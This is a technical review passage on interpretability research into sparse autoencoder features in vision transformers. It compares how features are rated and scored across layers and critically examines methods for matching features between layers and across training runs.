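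A feature can also pass as a position detector when it actually responds to content that tends to appear in one part of the image. Suppose a sky feature fires on 40% of the patches in the top third of the grid and on none below. Its mutual information with position is 0.17, even though it responds only to sky. The paper reports a clear gap between position detectors and all other features, which suggests that such cases are rare. Moving the same image content to another part of the grid would test this more directly.

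In early layers, the position detectors fire on particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers, their maps are more diffuse but together still cover the whole grid. The blur probably comes from attention mixing information from different positions, but some of it could also come from features that combine position with content, such as a layer 3 feature that fires on the left side of an object. Its average map would be diffuse even if it located that side exactly in every image, because objects appear in different places.

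### Why human ratings and automatic scores disagree

Human ratings dip in the middle layers, whereas Pach and colleagues' average monosemanticity scores for CLIP are lowest at the earliest layer they tested and much higher near the end. The two studies differ in almost every part of their set-up.

| | Human ratings | Monosemanticity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Nearly the whole network | From about half way to the end |
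| Training tokens | All tokens | Class token |
| Basis | Top patches, top images and class labels | Whole-image vectors of all images, weighted by activation |
| High if | A person sees a common pattern | Strongly activating images are similar overall |
| Active features | Depends on the SAE chosen for each layer | 20 on average |

The difference in depth explains much of the contradiction. Pach and colleagues' earliest attachment point is layer 11 of a 24-block model, in the middle of the network, and both measures rise from there to the late layers. The measures could disagree only in the first half, where people found many clear features but Pach and colleagues have no scores. The sorting test with GPT-4o can't provide the missing evidence, because too few features were active on the class token in layers 2, 5 and 8.

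Early patch-token features would probably have a low monosemanticity score if someone computed it. For example, the corner feature in layer 0 might fire on a window frame, a book and a chessboard. The vectors for the whole images would have little in common, but a rater who saw the three patches would notice the corner at once.

An SAE trained on all tokens mostly fits patches, so high ratings for its early-layer features are little evidence that an SAE trained only on the class token at those layers would also have clear features.

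Raters also see only the strongest activations, while many weaker ones can lower the score. This could happen at any depth, so it explains a general difference between the measures better than it explains the dip.

The display might contribute to the dip. Top patches are most useful for early features, while class labels and estimated output classes are, according to the paper, especially informative for late ones. Neither helps much with a feature for the space between two objects. Repeating the ratings without the class labels would show whether late features keep their advantage.

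The SAEs may also have differed in how many features were active at once. For each layer, the annotation study used an SAE that left less than 15% of the activation unexplained. Deeper layers generally needed more active features or a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction quality, although the last two layers needed less. Middle-layer SAEs may therefore have had more active features per token than early ones. In Pach and colleagues' tests on the post-projection output, SAEs with more active features had lower average scores, and people may likewise find their features harder to interpret.

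A study could easily distinguish between these explanations by collecting human ratings and automatic scores for one set of features at every layer, with class-token and patch-token features kept separate. For now, the safest interpretation is that patch-token features can be clear as early as the first layer.

### Features and the ImageNet hierarchy

With labelled images, researchers can compare layers without interpreting each feature by hand. ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from specific to general, such as from Pembroke corgi to corgi to dog. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used this hierarchy to test which layers have features for general categories. They trained a ReLU SAE with 12,288 features on the class token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2.

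Their main measure is ontological coverage. For feature $j$, let $C_j$ be the set of ImageNet classes on which it activates and $h_j$ the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. If $L(h_j)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category, then

$$\mathrm{coverage}(j) = \frac{|C_j|}{|L(h_j)|}.$$

One feature in layer 24 activates on seven species of bird and has a coverage of 0.119, so the smallest category that contains all seven must have 59 classes. The feature responds only to birds, but to a small fraction of the bird classes.

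Coverage alone does not distinguish general features from specific ones. A feature for a single class always has a coverage of 1, and so does a feature active on all 1,000 classes, because the smallest category containing them is the whole hierarchy. Olson and colleagues therefore also report the average number of steps from the activating classes up to the shared category, which is small for specific categories and large for general ones.

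A single unrelated class can also sharply lower the coverage of a good feature. Suppose a feature activates on all 59 bird classes and one breed of dog, and the smallest category that contains both has 400 classes. The feature's coverage falls from 1 to 0.15, although 59 of its 60 classes are birds.

In layer 24, most features activate either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. Features with high coverage become more common in the later layers that the paper shows, which are 28, 32 and 36. Layer 36 has 90 features that activate on more than one class and have a coverage of exactly 1, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. (The paper's discussion says that early layers align better with the hierarchy, which contradicts its own results.)

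Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, add a count over all 40 layers and two baselines.

| | Number | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |

The SAE features do much better than random vectors, so chance doesn't explain the high coverage. High coverage is still rare, at about one feature in a thousand. If the table leaves out single-class features, layer 36 supplies at least 90 of the 479, or 19%, compared with 2.5% per layer if they were spread evenly over 40 layers.

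The definition of coverage doesn't specify how often a feature must fire on a class's images for that class to count. A few odd images can add a stray class if the threshold is low, while a high threshold may exclude classes from a whale feature's count when the whales are hard to see. The counts could therefore change a lot with the threshold, though the contrast between layers 24 and 36 would probably remain.

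### Are the early class tokens empty?

In DINOv2's early layers, the class-token SAEs had very few active features and almost no reconstruction error. A linear classifier trained on the same class tokens could not identify the images' classes. Olson and colleagues conclude that the early class token contains no information.

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. A linear classifier can only use information that is linearly decodable, and its failure to identify objects is little evidence about whether colour or brightness is encoded. The SAEs' penalty could also hide small differences. Olson and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 at every layer. In the simplified case of perpendicular decoder directions of unit length, a feature is then active only if the component along its direction exceeds 5. If early class tokens vary by less than this, all features stay off, regardless of what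 the variation represents.

The result fits Joseph and colleagues' finding that few features were active on CLIP's class token in early layers. It also explains how early layers can look almost empty in one study and full of clear features in another. Annotators who looked at early features of an all-token SAE mostly saw features of patches, and patches carry image content from the start.

In the class token, the match between features and object categories increases late. Even at layer 24 of 40, few features match a general category. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the average monosemanticity score rises mostly after layer 17 of 24. This agreement is encouraging, but both measures favour features for kinds of objects. A feature for stripes would activate on zebras, tigers and some fabrics. The smallest category that contains all of these is huge, so the feature would have low coverage at any layer.

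### Matching features to labelled attributes

Such features would be more likely to match labels for parts, colours and patterns. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of objects. All its SAEs reconstruct the normalised class token from the final layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 or of a small DINOv2, so the study gives no evidence about depth. Its method could be used to compare layers, but its results give reason for caution about one of the scores.

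The method looks for features that are active on images with a given attribute. It measures the match with the F1 score, which is high if the feature is active on most images with the attribute and on few without it. Because an SAE may split one attribute among several features, the method can combine up to three of them and count the group as active if any member is.

For example, suppose six images show a bird with a striped belly. One feature is active on three of them and on nothing else, for an F1 of 0.67. Another is active on the other three and on one image without stripes, for an F1 of 0.60. Together they cover all six images with one mistake, and the F1 rises to 0.92. (The paper's formula for the overall score joins the features with "and", but its algorithm uses "or", as in this example.)

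A feature could also match a label because it responds to something that often appears alongside the labelled thing. In one COCO SAE, the four top images for the feature matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis scenes, one of them without a visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one thing changed. They replaced one attribute of a bird with another, such as a solid breast with a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a COCO photograph.

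The perturbation score measures whether the matched features respond to the edit. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 60% of the pairs and those for "solid" switch off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, out of a maximum of 2.

Klotz and colleagues give a reason for caution about the monosemanticity score. They compared trained SAEs with two controls, an untrained SAE and random activations. Their matching and perturbation scores were clearly lower for both controls, but the average monosemanticity score hardly changed. They note that the score was meant for single features and that averaging it over a whole dictionary was their own choice.

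Pach and colleagues' layer averages are also averages over whole dictionaries. If an untrained SAE scored higher after layer 22 than after layer 11, part of the rise with depth would come from the class token rather than from what the SAE learned. Late class tokens of similar images point in similar directions, so even a random direction could pick out images that are somewhat alike. Scoring an untrained SAE at each layer would be easy and would show how much of the rise is due to training.

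The matching score needs the same control. Untrained SAEs score higher with larger dictionaries, because a larger set of features contains more accidental matches. Klotz and colleagues subtract this untrained score as a baseline. Comparing layers would require a separate baseline for each layer and dictionaries of equal size. In their tests with CLIP, TopK SAEs with larger dictionaries often matched more labels but responded less reliably to the edits, so unequal dictionaries could easily create a false difference between layers.

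### What labels miss

Even detailed labels don't fully describe a dictionary. Klotz and colleagues found features that only partly matched "orange upperparts", because they also responded to birds with orange underparts. These features represented the colour but not the body part. For purple underparts, which are rare in CUB, the best features had no correct image among their top four. In other cases the feature seemed right and the label wrong, as with a bird whose breast was visibly striped but not labelled as striped.

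Features that match no label are harder to judge. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of them may represent low-level or background properties that the labels leave out. If so, the choice of labels would strongly affect a comparison of layers. An early layer's colour, line and position features would match almost none of COCO's object labels, but some would match CUB's labels for colours and patterns. If late layers scored higher with both sets of labels, the result would be much more convincing than with object labels alone.

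### Do features run from simple to semantic?

Other researchers have described a similar progression based on examples. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, trained ReLU SAEs with 32,768 features at layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 of CLIP ViT-L/14, counting from 0. They found colours and simple textures in the early layers, objects in the middle layers and whole scenes in the deepest ones. They note that this agrees with PatchSAE (2025), whose training set-up they followed.

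For case studies of a model that answers questions about images, Lim and colleagues chose the SAE at layer 18 because its features corresponded well to objects. The language model in that system receives CLIP's activations from layer 22, four blocks later.

These descriptions are based on selected examples without counts, so they can't show how sharp the transitions are. The annotation study is much stronger in this respect, but part of its trend follows from how it defines the categories. Lines and shapes have to appear within a patch, while objects and semantic concepts can extend over many patches. The supervised ViT has a feature for round shapes in layer 6 and one for round fruit in layer 8. A late feature that responds to the outline of a whole fruit would not fit the definition of a shape, so an annotator would probably call it an object, even if it detects only roundness.

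Class labels in the display could bias annotators the same way. If every top image is labelled "Granny Smith", an annotator might describe the feature as detecting that kind of apple, when it may respond to anything green and round. The researchers cross-checked their annotations, but they report no rate of agreement between annotators and acknowledge that the categories are subjective.

The share of simple features can fall even if their number stays the same, because the dictionaries in the annotation study differ in size from layer to layer. For example, 450 colour features would make up 30% of an early dictionary with 1,500 features, but only 15% of a later one with 3,000. Multiplying each share by the size of its dictionary would show whether the number of colour features also falls.

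Individual features, including some from the circuits of connected features that the researchers built, confirm that the two kinds coexist. The supervised ViT already has a feature for cat whiskers in layer 2, and CLIP still has one for a red line in layer 9. The mix of features therefore changes gradually with depth, and a layer number alone is a poor guide to what any one feature represents.

It is less clear whether the last stage consists of objects or scenes. VisualScratchpad reports scene-level features in CLIP's deepest layers, but the annotation study has no category for scenes, so its annotators would have had to label a feature for a beach party "semantic" or "background". The annotation study also seems to leave out the final block. The two studies could be describing similar features differently.

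The broad trend appears in all three models of the annotation study. Its charts for CLIP and DINOv2 show patterns similar to those of the supervised ViT, and it found curve and position detectors in all three. Only the supervised ViT learned from class labels, so the trend can't be a product of training on categories. The paper's text doesn't break down the dip in the middle layers by model.

The evidence for the progression is strongest in the early layers, because the test with artificial curves does not depend on anyone's description of a feature. In the late layers, the counts of features that match WordNet categories are also independent of the annotators, but they cover only the class token of one DINOv2 model. The evidence for the middle layers depends almost entirely on the annotators' judgement.

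All of these comparisons across layers also used SAEs trained on ImageNet, where most photographs show one main object. An SAE can only learn features that its training images contain, and ImageNet has hundreds of kinds of animals but few abstract patterns. SAEs trained on satellite images or close-ups of fabrics might find far more features for texture and layout in the same late layers.

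## Matching individual features between layers

Two layers can have the same share of colour features without having any in common. Finding out whether a feature persists from one layer to another requires matching it with a particular feature in the other layer's dictionary. Features can't be matched by number, because an SAE's features have no inherent order, so feature 12 at layer 5 normally has nothing to do with feature 12 at layer 9.

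### Why whole-layer similarity is not enough

Researchers often compare layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives one number for a pair of layers. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers on the same images, with one row per image and every column shifted to a mean of zero. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

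where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall rescaling, and the layers can have different widths.

CKA between two layers can be high even when almost all the features are replaced. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated features, one with a variance of 100 and 99 with a variance of 1. If the next layer keeps the large feature and replaces the other 99 with new ones of the same size, CKA is 10,000/10,099, or 0.99. CKA can also be low when no features are replaced. It falls to 0.03 if the next layer keeps all 100 features but reduces the large one's variance to 1 and increases another's to 100.

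Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) show the same problem on a real network in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They computed CKA between layer 8 after one epoch of training and every other combination of layer and epoch, then traced individual features from the same starting point. CKA captured the general trend, but the individual features followed quite different patterns.

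### Comparing two features

One way to compare two features is to compute the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Another is to run both SAEs on the same images and compute either the correlation between the features' activations or the Jaccard index of the sets of images that activate them.

| Measure | What it compares | Needs activations of equal dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | The directions that the features write | Yes |
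| Correlation of profiles | How strongly the features activate on each image | No |
| Jaccard index | Which images activate the features | No |

Comparing the directions of two features by cosine across CLIP's projection requires first mapping the residual-stream direction into the output space. Their activation profiles can be compared without any mapping, because both have one entry per image.

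Cosine similarity can also be misleading between two residual-stream layers of equal width. If a block removes the "dog" direction and writes the same information along a new one, the two dog features may have a cosine similarity close to zero even though they activate on the same images.

Profiles have the opposite weakness. Features for things that usually appear together, such as cows and fields, can have nearly the same profile unless the profiles have a separate entry for each patch. Both measures are therefore worth computing where the dimensions allow it. Comparing a patch-token feature with a class-token feature first requires reducing the patch activations to one number per image, such as their maximum.

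The next step is to decide which pairs count as matches. Best match pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other dictionary, and several features can share a partner. One-to-one assignment gives every feature a different partner and chooses the pairs that maximize total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm computes this assignment efficiently.

The two procedures can disagree even in a tiny case.

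| | Later feature P | Later feature Q |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier feature A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Earlier feature B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Best match pairs both A and B with P, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one assignment pairs A with Q and B with P, because pairing A with P and B with Q gives a much lower total. The average drops to 0.80, and A is no longer paired with its closest counterpart.

One-to-one assignment also leaves some features unmatched if the dictionaries differ in size. At an expansion factor of 64, an SAE on ViT-L/14's residual stream has 16,384 more features than one on the post-projection output, so at least that many residual-stream features would be unmatched, regardless of the projection's effect.

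### When a feature splits

Suppose an SAE at one layer has a dog feature that is active on 100 of 10,000 images, and at a later layer one feature is active on 50 of those images and a second feature on the other 50. No information about dogs has been lost, and the later layer also distinguishes two kinds of dog.

The best match nevertheless looks mediocre. The dog feature and either of its successors share 50 images out of 100, so their Jaccard index is 0.50. If activations are simply on or off, the correlation is

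$$\frac{0.005 - 0.01 \times 0.005}{\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}\,\sqrt{0.005 \times 0.995}} \approx 0.71 .$$

If four successors each fired on 25 images, the best match would have a Jaccard index of 0.25 and a correlation of about 0.50. A researcher who required a correlation of 0.7 would count the first dog feature as preserved and the second as lost.

Two features that respond to different things can score about the same. If each is active on 75 images and they share 50, their Jaccard index is also 0.50 and their correlation is 0.66. Containment, the share of one feature's images on which the other is also active, distinguishes the two cases. In the split, the dog feature is active on all of a successor's images, whereas here each feature is active on only two thirds of the other's.

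Combining features also reveals the split, since the two successors together are active on the same 100 images as the dog feature. Klotz and colleagues match an attribute with up to three features, and their method could be used here with the earlier feature in place of the label. The search needs a control, because testing more combinations produces more accidental matches.

One-to-one assignment handles feature splitting worst. If a dog feature splits into two more specific features in a later layer, the method matches it with one of them and has to match the other with something unrelated or leave it out. Late layers seem to have more specific features than middle layers, so splitting may be common in comparisons between them, where researchers want to measure change.

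### Features across layers and training

Järve and colleagues matched features across the layers of a vision transformer and over the course of its training. They trained ViT-Tiny, a supervised model with 12 blocks and a width of 192, on ImageNet for 300 epochs, reaching 72.55% accuracy. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs on the class token at each layer and at many epochs. Each SAE had 960 features, with an average of 32 active. The activation profiles cover the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

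To test whether a feature $k$ from the SAE at a reference point $\mathcal A$ (one layer at one epoch) also exists at another point $\mathcal B$, the researchers compute two scores. Both are based on Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which depends only on the order of the activations, not their size.

The fixed-SAE score applies the SAE from $\mathcal A$ to the activations at $\mathcal B$ and correlates the feature's new profile with its original one. The independent-SAE score uses the SAE trained at $\mathcal B$ and takes the best match among its features. The final score is the larger of the two:

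$$r_k = \max\Big(\rho\big(z_k^{\mathcal A},\, z_k^{\mathcal B \leftarrow \mathcal A}\big),\ \max_j \rho\big(z_k^{\mathcal A},\, z_j^{\mathcal B}\big)\Big).$$

Here $z_k^{\mathcal B \leftarrow \mathcal A}$ is the profile that the old SAE produces at the new point.

A low fixed-SAE score can mean that the feature is gone, or that the network has rotated, shifted or split it so that the old encoder no longer detects it correctly. A low independent-SAE score can also mean that the feature is gone, or that the SAE at $\mathcal B$ did not learn it even though the information is there. Splitting lowers this score too, as in the dog example. If both scores are low, the feature has probably disappeared as a single direction, but neither score measures information that is not linearly readable.

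The fixed-SAE score also requires both points to have the same width, which holds throughout ViT-Tiny's residual stream. It could not compare points on opposite sides of CLIP's projection, whereas the independent-SAE score could.

For each feature, Järve and colleagues keep the layers and epochs whose score is more than half the feature's second-highest score. The highest score is always 1, the feature's similarity to itself. They then compute the feature's average layer at each epoch and classify the feature.

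- A spread feature has a localisation score below 0.5, on a scale from 0 for equal similarity at all 12 layers to 1 for similarity at a single layer.
- A migrating feature is not spread, and its average layer moves by more than one layer between the start and the end of its active period.
- A stable feature is neither spread nor migrating. Its average layer moves by less than half a layer, and it spends at least 70% of its weighted activity within one layer of a fixed position.

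Most results are shown as heatmaps, with few exact percentages. Migration to deeper layers is rare, peaking at 4% of the features from any reference point. Migration to earlier layers is more common and mostly happens in the first part of training. Where it is strongest, the average shift is about 2.5 layers. Features found after the first epoch mostly move from around layers 3–5 to layers 1–3.

Features in deep layers stabilize earlier in training than those in shallow layers, and a larger share of them become stable. Spread features occur throughout training but are most common early on and in the early layers. Some early-layer features last through most of training, but in the middle and deep layers, features that appear early in training tend to disappear soon. Järve and colleagues link the long lifetimes to the residual stream, which can carry an early feature forward.

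The mix of feature types also changed during training. Among the features that the researchers sorted by type, 70 of 825 (8%) were specific to one ImageNet class after the first epoch, compared with 461 of 1,406 (33%) after the last. They found no clear relation between a feature's type and its migration. A second model, trained on ten ImageNet categories, showed broadly similar migration, but its features that moved earlier came mostly from late layers instead of early ones.

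The localisation formula always classes a feature as spread if the feature passes its threshold at four or more layers throughout training. The migration counts therefore leave out features that persist through much of the network, even if their position changes.

A feature can also count as migrating without leaving its original layer. Suppose it is detectable only at layer 8 in the first half of training and at layers 5, 6, 7 and 8 in the second. Its average layer falls from 8 to 6.5, and its mean localisation is about 0.55, so it counts as having moved earlier. Many of these cases would be better described as features becoming detectable at earlier layers than as features moving.

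### Does taking the maximum inflate matches?

The final score is the maximum of two parts, so an absent feature can look present if either part is high by chance. If each part independently had a 5% chance of passing a threshold by accident, the final score would pass almost 10% of the time. One of the parts, the independent-SAE score, is itself a maximum over up to 960 candidates.

With 50,000 images, related features are a much bigger source of false matches than chance. A typical feature is active on about 3% of the images, and the best correlation among 960 unrelated features of that frequency would be only about 0.015. But suppose one layer has a feature for a single breed of dog, and another has only a feature for five similar breeds, including that one. If the five breeds are equally common and together make up 0.5% of the images, the correlation between the two features is about 0.45,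 even though the second layer has no feature for the single breed.

The threshold does little to exclude such matches because it is set at half of each feature's own best score away from its reference point. If that best score is 0.45, any score above 0.225 counts as a match, and if it is 0.10, any score above 0.05 counts. A feature with no real counterpart can therefore still appear to have counterparts in other layers.

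A relative threshold cancels inflation that is the same everywhere, but the two parts of the score probably fail at different distances. The fixed SAE should work best near its own layer, where the residual stream has changed little, so matches further away depend more on the independent SAEs. A change in the final score with depth may therefore partly reflect this shift from the fixed SAE to the independent ones.

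Taking the maximum of the two scores is reasonable for avoiding declaring a feature lost too early, since each score can miss a feature that the other detects. But it overestimates how many features persist. Reporting the scores separately would show how often they disagree. Shuffling the images at $\mathcal B$ would measure the effect of chance, and matching features between two SAEs at the same point would show what a true match normally scores. Järve and colleagues include neither control, and they say stronger claims would need several seeds.

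### Clusters instead of SAE features

Another way to match parts of two layers is to compare clusters of activation vectors. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) applied this method to four vision transformers of the same size: a supervised model, CLIP, DINO and MAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels. They collected activations from a quarter of ImageNet's training images, mostly using one pooled group of patch tokens per image. They compressed these vectors to at most 50 dimensions and clustered them by density. They treated each cluster as a concept, and a vector can belong to several clusters to different degrees.

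Vielhaben and colleagues compare two layers with a version of the Rand index. The basic index is the share of pairs of inputs that both clusterings put together or both keep apart. For example, if one layer groups four images as {1, 2} and {3, 4} and another as {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the two layers agree on three of the six pairs, so the index is 0.5. Their version replaces "together or apart" with the distance between the two inputs' degrees of membership.

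For CLIP, DINO and MAE, the patch-token layers form two blocks, with the break between layers 6 and 7 of 12. From layer 7 on, the clusters match ImageNet classes much better and the patches' positions much less. In the supervised model, the number of clusters and their agreement with the classes instead jump between layers 9 and 10. It is therefore risky to assume that a given layer has the same kind of features in every ViT, even when the architecture is the same.

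The index also splits into contributions from individual pairs of clusters. The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to match DINO's clusters at layer 6 with MAE's. Clusters for zebra stripes and for blurriness had close counterparts, but some clusters for complex or vertical textures did not. The same procedure could match clusters at two layers of one model.

Vielhaben and colleagues checked how often a layer's most similar layer was one of its neighbours. For patch tokens, this was true of 90% to 100% of layers, depending on the model. When concepts were described more simply, as principal components, the range was 45% to 100%. They also ran their own clustering twice from different starting points, and in late layers the two runs had a similarity of about 0.84 for most models.

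That 0.84 is a useful baseline, but it is not the percentage of concepts that reappeared. Rand indices can be high by chance when there are many clusters. Two unrelated divisions of the images into 100 equal groups would agree on 98% of pairs, because most pairs are in different groups in both divisions. The version with degrees of membership may have a quite different chance level, so only comparisons between its values are easy to interpret.

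The Rand index is also much less sensitive to splitting than best match is. If a cluster of 100 images splits into two clusters of 50 and the other 9,900 images stay as they were, only 2,500 of about 50 million pairs change. The index stays above 0.9999, although the best match for that cluster has a Jaccard index of 0.50. The Rand index is therefore better for measuring large reorganisations than changes to a single feature.

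These clusters also differ from SAE features. An image of a striped cat can activate both a stripe feature and a cat feature at full strength, whereas clustering tends to put the image mainly in one group. The geometry of the patch tokens changes at layers 6 and 7, but an SAE's dictionary may or may not change at the same depth.

### One dictionary for several layers

Training a single dictionary on several layers avoids matching features afterwards. Researchers developed two versions of this idea on language models.

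The simpler method is the multi-layer SAE, an ordinary SAE that receives the vectors from different layers as separate training examples. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained this kind of SAE on the residual stream of every layer. Each feature has the same decoder direction at every layer, so one can record the layers at which it is active.

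Lawson and colleagues found that, for a single token, a feature was often active at only one layer. That layer differed between tokens, so the feature appeared to span many layers when the researchers added up its activity over all tokens. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on afterwards, because the residual stream preserves what earlier layers have written. In larger models, where neighbouring layers were more alike, features were active at more layers at once.

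A multi-layer SAE can miss a feature whose direction changes between layers, because it would need a second dictionary entry for the new direction. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with learned linear maps that bring each layer into a common coordinate system, but the results were similar. In a ViT, the shared dictionary could cover the residual stream after every block but not CLIP's post-projection output, which has fewer dimensions.

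A crosscoder gives each layer its own encoder and decoder but computes one shared set of activations:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} E_\ell^\top x_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat x_\ell = D_\ell z + b_\ell .$$

A crosscoder has separate matrices for each layer, so a feature can have a different direction at each one. This means a crosscoder could also include layers on both sides of the projection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also describes a causal variant, in which the features for a layer read only from that layer and earlier ones.

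But a shared activation does not guarantee a shared feature. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers of four language models and tested how much each feature depended on each layer. They set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured the relative change $S_\ell$ in the feature's activation. Their functional coherence is

$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell},$$

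which is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. If removing one layer changes the activation by 80%, removing another changes it by 60% and removing each of the other six changes it by 5%, the coherence is 1.7/0.8, or about 2.1.

In standard crosscoders, the average was about 2, even though the sizes of the decoder directions suggested that features spanned more than seven layers. Researchers commonly use these sizes to estimate a feature's range of layers, but this result shows that such estimates can be badly wrong.

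Coherence shows which layers the crosscoder uses to detect a feature, but the network may also represent that feature in other layers. If all eight layers contain the same information, the encoder can read it from one of them without using the rest. A coherence of 2 therefore doesn't prove that the feature is absent from the other six.

Demou and colleagues roughly doubled the coherence by making the layers share parameters and randomly hiding 5% of the layer inputs during training. They also measured how well features identify categories of text. Standard crosscoders scored 13 to 18 points lower than SAEs trained on single layers in three of the four models, while the new version scored higher than both. Sharing parameters without hiding layers gave the best scores but left coherence at about 2, so features that depend on more layers were not better at this task.

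*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), which covers CLIP-sized ViT-B/32 models, appears to be the closest published work on matching features between layers of a single ViT. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from layer $i$ can contribute to the MLP outputs of layer $i$ and all later layers, with a separate decoder direction for each. This gives an explicit list of the layers each feature contributes to.

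The cross-layer transcoders performed about as well as separate transcoders for each layer when they replaced the MLPs. Replacing the MLPs in late layers kept performance close to the original model's, but replacing them at all layers and on all tokens lowered it. The evidence is therefore weakest for the features of patch tokens in early layers. Even a perfect replacement would show only that the features' contributions can imitate the MLPs, not that the same feature is present in the residual stream at every layer.

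### Two SAEs at the same point already disagree

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn different features, which limits how well features can match in any comparison between separately trained SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched features one-to-one between SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

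Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one MLP of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so they aren't simply failures of training. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training and ReLU SAEs increased it. A cross-layer comparison should therefore use the same type of SAE at every layer. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), for example, a ReLU SAE learned features that looked like whole digits on images of handwritten digits, while TopK and two similar types learned mostly pen strokes.

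Paulo and Belrose found that most features had the same partner under best match and one-to-one assignment, and that the proportion of shared features was almost the same. This suggests that either procedure is adequate for SAEs of equal size attached at the same point, but feature splitting could make the choice matter more between layers.

Training SAEs from the same random starting weights can also make different layers look too similar. In 2024, Nikita Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers of the language model Gemma 2 and found good agreement. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the team that trained those SAEs that all of them had started from the same random seed. The features may therefore have matched partly because of their shared starting weights. Using a different seed for each layer avoids this problem.

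Two SAEs can span the same subspace even when their individual features don't match closely. For example, if one SAE represents a plane with two perpendicular directions and another represents the same plane with those directions rotated by 45 degrees, every best match has a cosine of only 0.71. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in language models in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Unstable features often belonged to low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared from run to run, while stable features carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction.

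### Archetypal SAEs

For vision models, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured stability across four runs that differed only in the random seed. Their measure is the average cosine between unit-length decoder directions after the best one-to-one assignment $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)} .$$

A TopK SAE on DINOv2 had an average cosine of 0.542. Fel and colleagues interpret values near 0.5 to mean that, to a first approximation, half the features reappear and half are new. The average alone can't establish that split, because it would be the same if every feature had a partner with a cosine of 0.54.

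Their remedy restricts where decoder directions can point. In an archetypal SAE, each direction is a weighted average of real activation vectors, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. Using all the training vectors would be too expensive, so the researchers first reduced them to 32,000 cluster centres $C$. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, also allows a small deviation $\Lambda$:

$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

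Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ fixed. This prevents the SAE from learning a direction far from all the data just because it reduces the reconstruction error in one run.

| SAE on DINOv2 | Variance explained | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.9% | 0.710 | 86.8 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 | 141.6 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 5.9 |

RA-SAE is much more stable than TopK and reconstructs almost as well. Part of the gain in stability may come from the shape of its dictionary. Its stable rank is 5.9, which on the usual definition means that a single direction accounts for about 17% of the dictionary's total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. This tends to raise the cosine even between largely unrelated features, so a cosine of 0.927 is weaker evidence of stability than it would be for a TopK dictionary.

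Initialization could matter too. In the published pseudocode, every decoder direction begins at one of the cluster centres, in a fixed order. If the four runs used the same centres, they also began with the same dictionary. Computing the centres separately for each run would test whether this matters, and comparing activation profiles would show whether matched features respond to the same images.

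Archetypal SAEs would make comparisons between layers less noisy, but they do not match features between layers by themselves. Each layer has its own activations and therefore its own cluster centres, so a researcher still has to choose a measure and a matching procedure.

### Which cross-layer studies report a baseline?

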